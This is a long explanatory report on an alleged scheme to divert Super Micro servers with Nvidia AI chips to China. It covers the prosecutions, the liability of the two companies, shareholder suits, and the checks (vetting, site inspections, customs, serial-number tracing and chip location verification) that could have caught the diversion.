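Sun's sentencing date suggests that he might be cooperating. He is due back in court on September 8, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, 11 months after his plea and about six months after Liaw's trial should begin. Federal courts often sentence defendants within a few months of a guilty plea, but when a defendant is going to testify, prosecutors usually ask the judge to wait so the judge can consider the testimony. The court may have had other reasons to wait, such as wanting to hear the trial evidence before deciding how large Sun's role was.

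MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* adds that the plea became public through newly unsealed court documents. Courts sometimes seal a plea to protect a cooperating defendant, but this news came out one day later, so the sealing is weak evidence of cooperation.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no conspiracy at all, but it is weaker evidence of who took part. Sun could not have conspired alone, but his partners could have been Chang, Broker-1 or Company-1's executives, without Liaw. A defendant who pleads guilty normally has to tell the judge what he did, and news reports do not say whether Sun named Liaw in his account.

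Jurors also cannot use Sun's plea as evidence to convict Liaw. If Sun never testifies, they might not hear about it, because Liaw's lawyers would have no chance to question him about what he admitted. If he does testify, they will probably learn of the plea, but the judge will tell them to use it only to decide how much to believe him.

Sun's testimony could matter far more than his plea. He texted Liaw about the August audit, Liaw replied "That's spectacular!", and Sun could tell the jury whether Liaw knew at that point that the boxes contained dummies. A jury may convict on an accomplice's word if it believes him. But Liaw's lawyers could point out that Sun wants a shorter sentence and has admitted to a conspiracy to deceive the government, so prosecutors would want other evidence to support his account, such as the photographs Liaw allegedly received.

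Prosecutors can probably show the jury Sun's texts even if he doesn't testify. Messages that one conspirator sends to help the conspiracy are generally admissible against another, as long as the judge finds it more likely than not that the conspiracy existed and that both people belonged to it. But the meaning of the most important texts is in dispute, and if Sun doesn't testify, neither side can question him about them in front of the jury.

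### A trial without Chang

US courts cannot begin a criminal trial in a defendant's absence, so the charges against Chang will stay open until he returns voluntarily or another government hands him over. He is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so if he is there, American prosecutors cannot require Taiwan to hand him over. Taiwan could prosecute him itself.

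Unless prosecutors add defendants, Liaw will be tried alone. Jurors can still see the surveillance video and hear about the false leases if the judge accepts them as evidence of the conspiracy. But the two men most closely connected with that evidence won't be on trial with him, so prosecutors will have to keep showing how it relates to Liaw.

Chang's absence could hurt either side. He should know whether Liaw had any part in choosing the "friendly" auditor or producing the false leases, but prosecutors cannot offer him a deal for that information while he is a fugitive. They can try to use his messages as they would Sun's, but Liaw's lawyers will not be able to question him about them. The defense would also lose a useful witness if Chang is the only person who could say that Liaw knew nothing. Jurors may well be tempted to blame an absent man, but that would help Liaw only if they believed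 Chang had hidden the scheme from him.

### How have other chip cases ended?

Prosecutors have brought several other cases over AI chips. The first conviction came in November 2025, after Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, pleaded guilty, according to the local US attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). In most of the other cases, prosecutors had only filed charges when the case became public.

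| Defendants | Alleged or admitted conduct | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s | Guilty pleas in 2025, with Hsu's sentencing scheduled for February 18, 2026 |
| Fanyue Gong | Hired workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand | Charged in 2025, up to 10 years |
| Benlin Yuan | Helped to recruit inspectors for mislabeled chips and told them to hide that the chips were going to China | Charged in 2025, up to 20 years |
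| Two Americans and two Chinese citizens in Florida | Exported advanced chips to China | Charged with export and money laundering offenses |
| A Chinese citizen and two Americans | Tried to order servers in the names of Thai companies | Charged with conspiracy |
| Greg Lui | Sent $300 million worth of AI servers to China | Charged in 2026 |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Conspired to divert Super Micro servers | Guilty plea in 2026, with sentencing scheduled for September 8, 2027 |

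The details about Hsu's purchases, Gong and Yuan come from Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, and the details about the Florida case come from Mondaq.

Prosecutors had strong evidence against Hsu. He had acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without a license, which made it very hard to deny that he acted willfully. His company operated from a vacant office suite and labeled the chips "Computer Servers" on shipping papers. KEDT reported that more than $50 million in wire transfers came from companies and people with ties to China. Agents also stopped one of his shipments in Atlanta, which contained 32 chips.

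Investigators had physical evidence against Gong too. An undercover agent watched workers change the labels in a New Jersey warehouse on May 12, 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day. But prosecutors mentioned no seized servers when they announced the charges against Liaw, and the hardware in their published photographs is fake. They also have to show the state of mind of a senior executive whose company really did make and sell servers, while Hsu ran what prosecutors called a shell company. I therefore expect Liaw's trial to depend much more on messages and witnesses.

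We can't tell from Hsu's or Sun's plea how a jury would respond to such evidence. Both men gave up their right to a trial, presumably because they thought they would lose or wanted a lighter sentence. Hsu's case is also much smaller than Liaw's. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China, a tenth of the value of the servers that allegedly went there in the spring of 2025 alone.

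If the jury convicts Liaw, his sentence will probably be well below the 20-year maximum. Federal judges start with guidelines that they must consider but do not have to follow. For someone with no criminal record who evades national security export controls, the guidelines have long recommended about five to 6½ years. Extra time for leading a large scheme and obstructing justice could raise that to 10 to 12½ years. A guilty plea usually lowers the range by about a quarter, and a judge can go lower still for a defendant who helps prosecutors. Even the lower range would mean Liaw spending much of his seventies in prison.

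## What did Super Micro and Nvidia know?

Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. Both companies say they followed the law, and Super Micro says the defendants deceived it. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) said the company appeared to be a victim of "elaborate schemes" that had fooled federal authorities and its own compliance team.

Liaw was a director and senior vice president of Super Micro, so if he knew that the servers were going to China, at least one person near the top of the company knew. It is unclear whether anyone else did, or whether other employees ignored signs that should have made them stop the sales.

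### What must a seller do about warning signs?

US export rules define knowledge broadly. A seller counts as knowing that goods will go to China if it is sure they will or is aware of a high probability that they will. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller chose to disregard facts it knew or to avoid learning more. Under Commerce Department guidance, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

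A seller that sees nothing suspicious may normally take a customer's word about who will use the goods. Once a warning sign appears, the seller has to look into it. If the concern remains, the guidance is to drop the sale or take the facts to the Commerce Department. A company that tells its staff not to ask awkward questions gains no protection and may face a harsher penalty.

On May 13, 2025, the department published a list of warning signs specific to AI chips. One is a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. Company-1 closely fits this description if prosecutors are right that it lacked space, but the list came out near the end of the alleged spring shipments. Under older guidance, sellers were already meant to be wary of orders that did not fit the buyer's business.

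Super Micro had several reasons for caution before those shipments. Its compliance staff had put holds on Company-1's orders and audited the customer in the autumn of 2024. According to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, The Information, citing a person close to the Commerce Department, reported that December that Nvidia had requested spot checks on buyers in Southeast Asia.

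In late February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, two of them for allegedly deceiving a server supplier about who would receive its products. On March 3, the country's law minister publicly named Dell and Super Micro as the suppliers of the servers under investigation, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the minister did not know whether they had stayed there. The alleged spring shipments through Company-1 began less than two months later.

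The Singapore case concerned different buyers, and the suppliers were its alleged victims. Still, it showed Super Micro that a written promise about the end user could be worthless. By then the company had audited Company-1. Whether that audit met Super Micro's duty depends on what the "friendly" auditor knew. If Chang fooled him, Super Micro can say it asked and got a false answer. That argument would be much weaker if the auditor knowingly approved a false account, because he was a Super Micro employee.

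### The review that cleared "current" management

Super Micro's fullest answer is an internal review that it announced on April 7, 2026, and completed on August 20. Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, led the review. Angel, a former Deloitte audit partner, had joined the board in 2025, and Liu chaired its audit committee. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson did the work with AlixPartners, a consulting firm that specializes in tracing financial records. Super Micro said the two firms reported to Angel and Liu, who were to pass the findings to the four other independent directors. This arrangement kept the investigation at some distance from Liang and his wife, who also sit on the board.

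The company published a short announcement of the results but not the report. Companies often keep such reports private because publishing them can give opponents in court access to confidential legal advice. But without the report, outsiders can't check how many people the lawyers interviewed or whether they saw messages on employees' own phones. Those messages matter because the defendants allegedly planned the scheme on encrypted apps. Investigators hired by a company also can't force outsiders to talk, and Chang was a fugitive.

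Supermicro (2026) announced that the team had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion by the company. The finding doesn't cover Liaw, who was a senior manager until March, anyone else who had left by August, or managers below the senior level. It does cover Liang, and it is better evidence than his own denial because outside lawyers looked at the transactions.

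The company also said the team did not find that Super Micro had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". This could be true even if every allegation in the indictment is true, because the alleged sales to buyers in China went through Company-1, and neither Company-1 nor its country was restricted at the time.

Some coverage left out these limits. Gerut summarized the finding as no evidence that Super Micro sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals, omitting the words "directly" and "known". Authorities in Taiwan seized 50 servers that suspects had obtained by deception after Super Micro sold them to an authorized reseller. A review limited to direct sales would find nothing wrong with the company's part in that transaction.

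The team looked at the transactions in the indictment and at those of "a selection of other customers" who bought restricted products. Super Micro did not say how many other customers the team reviewed or how it chose them. A sample weighted toward fast-growing firms in Southeast Asia would be much more informative than a random one, because most buyers of AI servers are presumably honest.

The finding that the company's past accounts were still reliable is easier to accept, but it has little to do with smuggling. Company-1 apparently paid for its servers, and a real sale still counts as revenue if the buyer later breaks the law. The accounts could therefore be accurate even if most of the servers went to China.

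Super Micro also said that its compliance staff had acted in good faith and "with the support of management". That is hard to reconcile with parts of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw, a director, and Chang, a manager, pushed to lift holds that compliance staff had imposed, and that a compliance worker accepted entertainment from Company-1 during the August 2025 inspection. Perhaps the reviewers concluded that this worker had been careless rather than dishonest, or were describing the team as a whole.

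As a result of the review, Super Micro disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, and fired some of them. It did not say who they were, how many there were or what they had done, so the violations may have been unrelated to Company-1. But the review found misconduct by people other than the three men charged, which makes it harder for the company to blame everything on a few rogue individuals.

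Investors had reason to be skeptical because the one-director inquiry in 2024 had also cleared management. Gerut reports that the director, Susie Giordano, examined 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion, although Company-1 was allegedly already buying servers for customers in China.

The 2024 inquiry may have examined the wrong shipments. Its work on exports mainly concerned those that might have reached Russia, according to The National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026). The 2026 team at least examined the right customer. In 2024 the company said it had found no violations. In 2026 it does not dispute that the alleged conduct may have happened, but argues that the people responsible broke its policies.

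In 2024, Giordano's inquiry recommended that the company immediately replace its chief financial officer, David Weigand, but he was still in the job when Gerut reported on the new review 20 months later. By early November 2026, Mark Long held the post, according to *Super Micro Computer Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report on the company's quarterly results.

### Could prosecutors still charge Super Micro?

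Super Micro could be held criminally responsible for the defendants' alleged conduct. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), American courts have held companies criminally responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee does not have to be senior, and a policy against the conduct is not a complete defense. If prosecutors prove that the defendants acted to increase sales, that would be strong evidence that the alleged crime was meant to benefit Super Micro.

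The exception is an employee who acts against the company's interests purely for personal gain. Super Micro would struggle to argue that Liaw did this, because Company-1 allegedly paid Super Micro $2.5 billion and prosecutors have not described any private payment to him.

Even so, prosecutors often choose not to charge a company. They consider how many people took part, how well its compliance program worked, whether it cooperated and how much a conviction would hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. In this case, they may also have a tactical reason not to charge Super Micro before Liaw's trial is over. Part of their case is that the defendants deceived the company's auditors. They could argue that Super Micro was both deceived and guilty, since some employees may have lied to others, but a jury might find that confusing.

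The grand jury subpoena suggests that prosecutors are at least interested in Super Micro's own conduct. Besides records about the defendants, it covers information on the company's compliance program and internal controls, according to STL.News' *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation* (2026), which describes the company's annual report. Those records could help prosecutors show how Liaw got around the checks, and prosecutors would also need them to decide whether to charge Super Micro. The company says it is cooperating and is still handing over documents.

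The same prosecutors had sent subpoenas to Super Micro as early as October 22, 2024. Many of their requests overlapped with those in a later SEC subpoena, which covered issues raised by Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that had bet against Super Micro's shares. Super Micro's compliance team reportedly audited Company-1 that same October. There is no public sign that the subpoenas concerned that customer, but management knew from then on that federal prosecutors were examining the company.

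| Who is asking | Known requests | Subject | Super Micro's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors in Manhattan | Subpoenas in October 2024, grand jury subpoena disclosed in June 2026 | The people and facts in the indictment, compliance and internal controls | Cooperating and handing over documents |
| SEC | Subpoenas in November 2024 and April 2026 | Customers including Company-1, and issues in the Hindenburg report | Cooperating and handing over documents |
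| Commerce Department | Several requests, some of them still open | Customers and possible sales | Nobody has told the company that it is a target |
| Singapore | Investigation since February 2025 | Possible false declarations in server purchases | Says it has engaged with every request |

In Taiwan, where investigators have also questioned employees, the authorities have confirmed that the company is not a target, according to Supermicro's *Taiwan Business Update* (2026).

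A civil penalty from the Commerce Department may be more likely than criminal charges, because the department does not have to prove that a company acted willfully. It can demand up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. The maximum would be about $1 billion if that covered only the $510 million batch, and $5 billion if it covered all $2.5 billion in sales.

Settlements are usually much smaller. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales of about $1.1 billion to the Chinese company Huawei. At the same proportion of sales, Super Micro would pay about $140 million for the spring batch, or $680 million for everything Company-1 bought. Super Micro made a profit of $1.59 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, so it could pay either sum.

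Losing the right to export would be far worse for Super Micro, which makes servers on three continents using controlled American technology. The Commerce Department can bar a company from exporting for years, but it seldom does this to a large American manufacturer. It suspended Seagate's five-year ban, so the company could keep exporting as long as it kept to the settlement.

### The shareholders' case

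Six days after the arrests, a shareholder sued Super Micro, Liang and Weigand in federal court in California. Bhuva's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) was the first of three similar suits, which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley combined on July 13. She chose Mississippi's public pension fund and two Nordic asset managers, Storebrand and Handelsbanken Fonder, to lead the combined case. Three older suits, from 2024, concern the company's financial results and internal controls.

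Investors in the new case mainly object to how Super Micro described its risks. Its filings warned that employees "may engage in improper conduct" and that breaking export rules "may" lead to penalties, according to Levi & Korsinsky's *SMCI Investor Alert* (2026), an advertisement by a law firm looking for clients. The investors say this misled them because the violations were already happening. In other cases, federal appeals judges in California have accepted similar arguments that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has.

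The investors have to show that Super Micro misled them deliberately or recklessly, which will be hard if the people who wrote the warnings didn't know what Liaw was allegedly doing. The company can cite the August review on this point. The investors can answer that Liaw was a director, and that directors normally sign the annual report, where such warnings appear. If he knew of the scheme and signed the report, the court may have to decide whether his knowledge counts as the company's.

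Shareholders also allege in their suit that Cenly Chen, a former Super Micro executive in charge of business development, must have known that chips were going to China, ServerNews reports, citing The Telegraph. They say she decided how many racks of Nvidia equipment each customer received, and that her correspondence covered chips whose serial numbers later turned up in the diversion. They also suggest that she was forced out in April 2026. Prosecutors have not charged Chen, and no court has tested these claims.

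Super Micro denies that Chen helped allocate the chips or managed its relationship with Nvidia, and says she left by choice. Its emails should show who made the allocations. But even if the shareholders are right about her job, an executive who allocates scarce servers will write about thousands of them, including some that a customer later misuses. To show that she knew of any smuggling, the shareholders would need a message about where the servers were going.

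The suit also draws in Nvidia, because Chen is married to Jay Puri, who was then Nvidia's head of worldwide field operations. He left that job at the end of August 2026 but remains an adviser. ServerNews' sources say Puri controlled how many AI chips each server maker got. The marriage could have created a conflict of interest in allocating scarce chips, but it is not evidence that either of them knew about Company-1's customers.

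Investors in such cases usually can't demand internal documents until a judge decides their complaint is strong enough to proceed. For now, they have to rely largely on the indictment, public filings and people willing to talk. The fall in the share price after the arrests wiped out about $6.1 billion in market value, according to STL.News, so their potential claim is large. Damages might be lower than that, because some investors bought at lower prices or sold before the fall.

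### Weak internal controls

In February 2025, Super Micro disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. CFO Dive reports that the company had still not fixed them by March 31, 2026. Its planned fixes included better accounting software, checklists and closer checks on deals with related companies.

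Super Micro's fiscal year ended on June 30. If the company had even one material weakness in its controls on that date, American auditing rules require its auditor, BDO, to give an adverse opinion on those controls in the August annual report. The accounts could still be correct, and an auditor can approve them after extra testing.

These controls cover bookkeeping rather than exports, and fixing them might not have stopped any of the shipments. But export staff also rely on good records of who ordered what and how fast a customer is growing. If Super Micro had trouble tracking its own finances while its sales multiplied, it may have been slow to notice that Company-1 was buying more than it could use. It did notice enough to audit the customer twice.

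### Singapore's complaint

On November 12, 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs publicly accused Super Micro of giving "limited cooperation" to an investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases. The ministry had also received little information about the company from the US Department of Justice and the FBI despite repeated requests since September 2025, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

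Super Micro replied the next day that it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials. It described its dealings with Singapore slightly differently, saying it had volunteered information and engaged with all requests to date. A company can engage with a request without handing over everything requested, so the two accounts may differ less over what happened than over how much help was enough.

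Singapore has limited power to compel Super Micro to hand over evidence. The company's office there is a small room in a shared workspace, where a reporter found one employee, so most of the relevant documents are probably in California or Taiwan. Singapore's police would normally have to go through the US authorities to get them, and those authorities may not want to share evidence before Liaw's trial. Super Micro's lawyers also have reason to be careful about what the company tells a foreign government while an American grand jury is seeking its records.

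The complaint weakens Super Micro's portrayal of itself as a victim eager to help every investigator. It is not evidence that Super Micro knew about Company-1, which Singapore has not said it is investigating. Singapore's inquiry does include Megaspeed, which Super Micro says was never its customer.

### Should Nvidia have noticed?

Nvidia was further from the alleged scheme because it sold chips to Super Micro, not servers to Company-1, so the case against it rests on what it could have known. US officials say it should have noticed that OBON, a little-known company that is likely Company-1, did not have 100 megawatts of data center space. Engadget adds that Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centers. If the total was 300 megawatts, OBON would have needed a third of it.

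Nvidia also knew something about OBON through Siam AI, its cloud partner in Thailand. Anyone at Nvidia who could compare OBON's purchases with its announced $300 million project would have had an obvious reason to question the purchases.

An Nvidia spokesperson rejected the criticism in September 2026, saying that a "startup's growth plan in a friendly nation" is an opportunity for the United States, not a warning sign. The company added that servers can help a young company raise money and secure data center space because lenders accept them as collateral.

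This explains a first large order well. Cloud companies do borrow against their chips, and a firm that waited for a finished building before ordering might wait many more months for its servers. The explanation is much less convincing for a buyer that kept ordering for two years, because AI servers lose value quickly and earn nothing in a warehouse. It also fits poorly with the Commerce Department's list of warning signs, which has included a lack of power and space since May 2025.

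Nvidia's better defense may be that it had incomplete information. It has not said whether Super Micro told it how many servers OBON was buying. Sales records can also be misleading about where chips end up. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to customers in Singapore, but less than 1% of its revenue came from chips shipped there, according to a Singaporean official cited by Bangkok Post. Customers often pay from one country and take delivery in another, so an unusual sales total for one region isn't enough to identify a smuggler.

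Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he never got "a straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. Some of that demand was legal, since Chinese companies could rent computing power in the region. Nvidia has not had to explain the rest of it under oath. Engadget reports that Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, declined Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify.

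Nvidia's reported request for customer checks in late 2024 suggests that it took the risk seriously before most of Company-1's purchases. It also means that, months before the spring shipments, Nvidia had reason to suspect that some buyers in Southeast Asia no longer had their servers. What happened next is not public. If Super Micro reported that Company-1 had passed its audit, Nvidia could reasonably say that it had asked and received a false assurance. Nvidia would have a harder time explaining why it asked for the checks if nobody reported back and it kept supplying chips for the same customer.

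Officials say that Nvidia should have noticed, but the export rules set a higher standard than carelessness. To hold Nvidia responsible for knowingly supplying a diversion, the government would have to show that someone at the company was aware of a high probability that these servers were going to China. It has published no message or witness account showing this.

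## Would stronger checks have caught the diversion, and what has changed since?

An inspector could probably have exposed the dummy servers by choosing a few boxes at random and trying to switch on what was inside. That check takes little effort, but prosecutors say the Super Micro compliance worker who should have been in the warehouse was elsewhere.

Other checks do not depend on one person's visit. A seller can vet the buyer before shipping, customs officers can stop goods at a border, investigators can trace serial numbers, and a chip can report its approximate location. A case in Taiwan is a useful comparison because Super Micro servers there went through vetting, a site inspection and customs in turn.

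On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung said they had indicted nine people, eight of them over the export of servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer relative of the B200. The group ordered 130 servers from Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* (2026). Customers in China received 74 of them, and customs officers stopped the other 56. The defendants include one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two from Super Micro's. These are allegations, as in Liaw's case.

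### Vetting the buyer

Before a sale, the seller asks who will use the servers, where they will run and who owns the customer. The customer usually signs a promise not to pass the servers on to anyone in China. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold B300 servers only to buyers on an approved list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a Digitimes report on the indictment.

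A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech got onto that list and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. It bought them through Albatron Technology, an established Super Micro distributor listed on the local stock exchange. Because the sale went through Albatron, Super Micro never examined where Flying Tiger's money came from.

Super Micro also vetted Company-1, and its compliance staff were worried enough to hold some shipments. This check happens before there are any servers to count, so dummy servers can't help a buyer pass it. False documents can help, and prosecutors say Company-1 used false leases.

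The obvious remedy is to check the customer's claims with someone else. A landlord can confirm a lease, and an electricity supplier can confirm how much power a building receives. Servers that draw 100 megawatts need a very large grid connection. Of the missed opportunities, this was the easiest to take, since a few phone calls might have stopped the sales to Company-1 in 2024.

Even if a landlord answers honestly, a buyer could show the same real data center to three server makers and order enough from each to fill it. Only Nvidia or a government that sees all the orders could notice.

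The case of Greg Lui, a Californian arrested on October 1, 2026, also involves false paperwork. An official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) alleges that Lui used it, along with shipments through third countries, to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An FBI official says Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. If the charges are true, a large order looked ordinary simply because the buyer was American.

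### Inspecting the site

Inspectors can visit before delivery to see whether the buyer has room for the servers, and again afterward to see whether they are still there. In Taiwan, an order of eight or more B300 servers triggered a visit before delivery. Flying Tiger had arranged to use space at a data center run by Chief Telecom, but presented a price quotation instead of the lease it should have had.

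The inspectors visited in September 2025 and found a working data center that lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for 130 B200 servers. Each server draws about 14 kilowatts, so the order would have needed at least 1.8 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody raised the problem. A sales manager at Nvidia Taiwan allegedly emailed headquarters to say the inspection was complete, and a senior sales manager at Super Micro had coached the buyer on how to pass the review.

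The visit produced the right facts, but the sale went ahead anyway. Sales staff, who wanted the order, helped pass on the result. Chang allegedly did something similar for Company-1 when he arranged for the "friendly" auditor. A seller can reduce this risk by sending inspectors who answer to someone outside the sales department and requiring them to report specifics, such as rack counts, megawatts and serial numbers, instead of a pass or fail.

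Dummy servers can fool the second kind of inspection, after delivery, if the auditor only counts boxes, but they work poorly if the auditor opens some. If a share *f* of the boxes contain dummies and the auditor opens *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If all 2,107 units that Sun reported in August 2025 were dummies, opening one box would have been enough. If half were, opening five would have given a 97% chance of finding one. If only a tenth were, the auditor would have needed to open 29 for a 95% chance, which is perhaps a day's work.

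The auditor has to choose which boxes to inspect, since a host who chooses can put a few real servers at the front. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares chip inspections with nuclear ones and argues that they should be random or come at very short notice, so that nobody can move the evidence first. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the practical point applies here. Sun allegedly needed about 100 workers, forklifts and a shuttle bus to prepare for the August audit, and he would have struggled to arrange all of that with a day's notice.

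American officials generally need cooperation from the buyer or the local government to inspect a warehouse in Bangkok, and asking for it gives some warning. A seller can avoid this by including a right to unannounced visits in the sales contract and refusing the next order if the buyer turns the seller's inspectors away.

Inspections also depend on having enough officers to carry them out. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Most buyers in the region will therefore never meet one. Congress has since raised the annual budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security from about $191 million to about $235 million, but that money covers licensing and enforcement for every controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals. Company-1 allegedly spent more than ten times the new budget on servers in two years.

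### Customs

Replicas sitting in a warehouse can't fool customs officers, who inspect goods in transit and would find the real server in a box bound for China. Customs checks are therefore the natural answer to dummy servers, provided that officers have a reason to open the box and legal authority to seize it.

The 130 servers in the Taiwan case left, or tried to leave, by four routes.

| Declared or actual route | Servers | Result |
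|---|---|---|
| Directly to China, January 2026 | 16 | Delivered |
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Delivered |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | Delivered |
| To a company in Japan | 56 | Stopped by Taiwanese customs |

Officers noticed irregularities in the last shipment and demanded an export permit for strategic goods. The defendants applied for one using fake pages made from parts of Super Micro's website, according to Tom's Hardware, but the servers stayed in Taiwan.

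Customs therefore caught 43% of the order. That is unusually good, but it can't be taken as a typical detection rate, because smugglers who lose nothing are rarely indicted and the public rarely hears about them. Sixteen servers also got through the same border and went straight to China.

Tom's Hardware puts the profit on the first 74 servers that got through at $21.21 million, or about $287,000 each. With profits that high, smugglers can lose some servers and still make money.

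In Liaw's case, the important border was between Southeast Asia and China, and prosecutors have not said how the servers crossed it. Officers in Thailand enforce Thai law, so a missing US license may not be enough for them to hold a shipment. Taiwan could stop the 56 servers because it requires its own permit.

Malaysia introduced a similar permit for American AI chips in July 2025. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported that month that Malaysian officials had promised, under pressure from Washington, to look closely at chip imports. Malaysia has since seized several shipments. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

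The disclosure requirement may be more useful than the seizures. Customs already knows how many servers a company has imported. If it also knows how much electricity the company's data centers use, it can tell without a physical inspection when the servers aren't running there.

### Tracing serial numbers

Each server and each AI chip inside it has a serial number, and the manufacturer records which customer bought which numbers. But an inspector who reads only the labels can be fooled, because a hair dryer can loosen a label so that it can be moved to another server. Prosecutors say Sun and Broker-1 tried this in December 2025.

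A sticker doesn't prove which chips are inside a server, so it is better to switch the server on and read the numbers stored in the chips. Newer chips can also prove their identity with cryptography, using a secret key that the manufacturer stores inside the chip and that is hard to read or copy. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An empty metal box or a cheaper chip with a false label would fail this check.

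Nvidia offers a version of this in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works with Hopper chips, but its cryptographic check covers only Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin chips. It would therefore have tested the Blackwell B200s in the indictment more strictly than the Hopper H100s and H200s.

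Serial numbers can also link a server found in China to its first buyer, but only if someone there sees the server and reports it. Tracing may help convict a seller years later even if it didn't keep any chips out of China.

### Chips that report their location

Location checks use the time a chip takes to reply to a message to calculate how far away it could be. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a computer in Bangkok gets a signed reply within five milliseconds of sending a message, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away by fiber. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply could not have come from more than 750 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is about 800 kilometers from Bangkok, so the chip is not in China.

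A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because that would require the signal to travel faster. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to show which warehouse in Bangkok holds a server, but easily enough to tell Thailand from mainland China. It could be too coarse near a border such as Hong Kong's with Shenzhen.

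Dummy servers would fail this check because they cannot reply. But real servers that are still in their boxes cannot reply either, and Nvidia has defended young companies that buy servers before their data centers are ready. Company-1 could have said that its servers were waiting for a data center. Officials would need to set a deadline, perhaps six months after delivery, by which a server must either reply or be available for someone to open.

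Nothing suggests that Company-1's servers reported their location to anyone. Fleet Intelligence became generally available only in May 2026, after the arrests. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the free tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, as OBON planned to do through Siam AI.

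The customer installs a small program that sends readings from its servers to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The system estimates the GPUs' locations from these readings and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Company-1 alone allegedly bought between 50,000 and 80,000, so the coverage is still small. Nvidia has not given a date for the new requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

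The check could have prevented most of the diversion after the first batch, even though a smuggler would not install the program or would remove it before shipping the servers. Company-1 allegedly kept buying for two years. If its first few hundred servers had never reported from a Thai data center, Super Micro could have refused to send the next few thousand, as long as it was willing to lose the customer.

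Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation over possible diversion to China, gave Nvidia a similar signal by blocking some inspections. Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024, Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reports, and added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on November 25, 2026. The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang told senators on December 3 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

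### A license for Thailand and its neighbors

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters already needed a license for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

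In 2024 and 2025, Super Micro could decide for itself whether the Thai buyer was genuine. An exporter now has to give an official the buyer's name and the quantity before the servers leave, which closes the gap that Company-1 allegedly used. An official could also compare applications from Dell, Super Micro and everyone else, which no single seller can do. But the official would still be reading the applicant's own documents, and false leases can deceive governments as well as companies.

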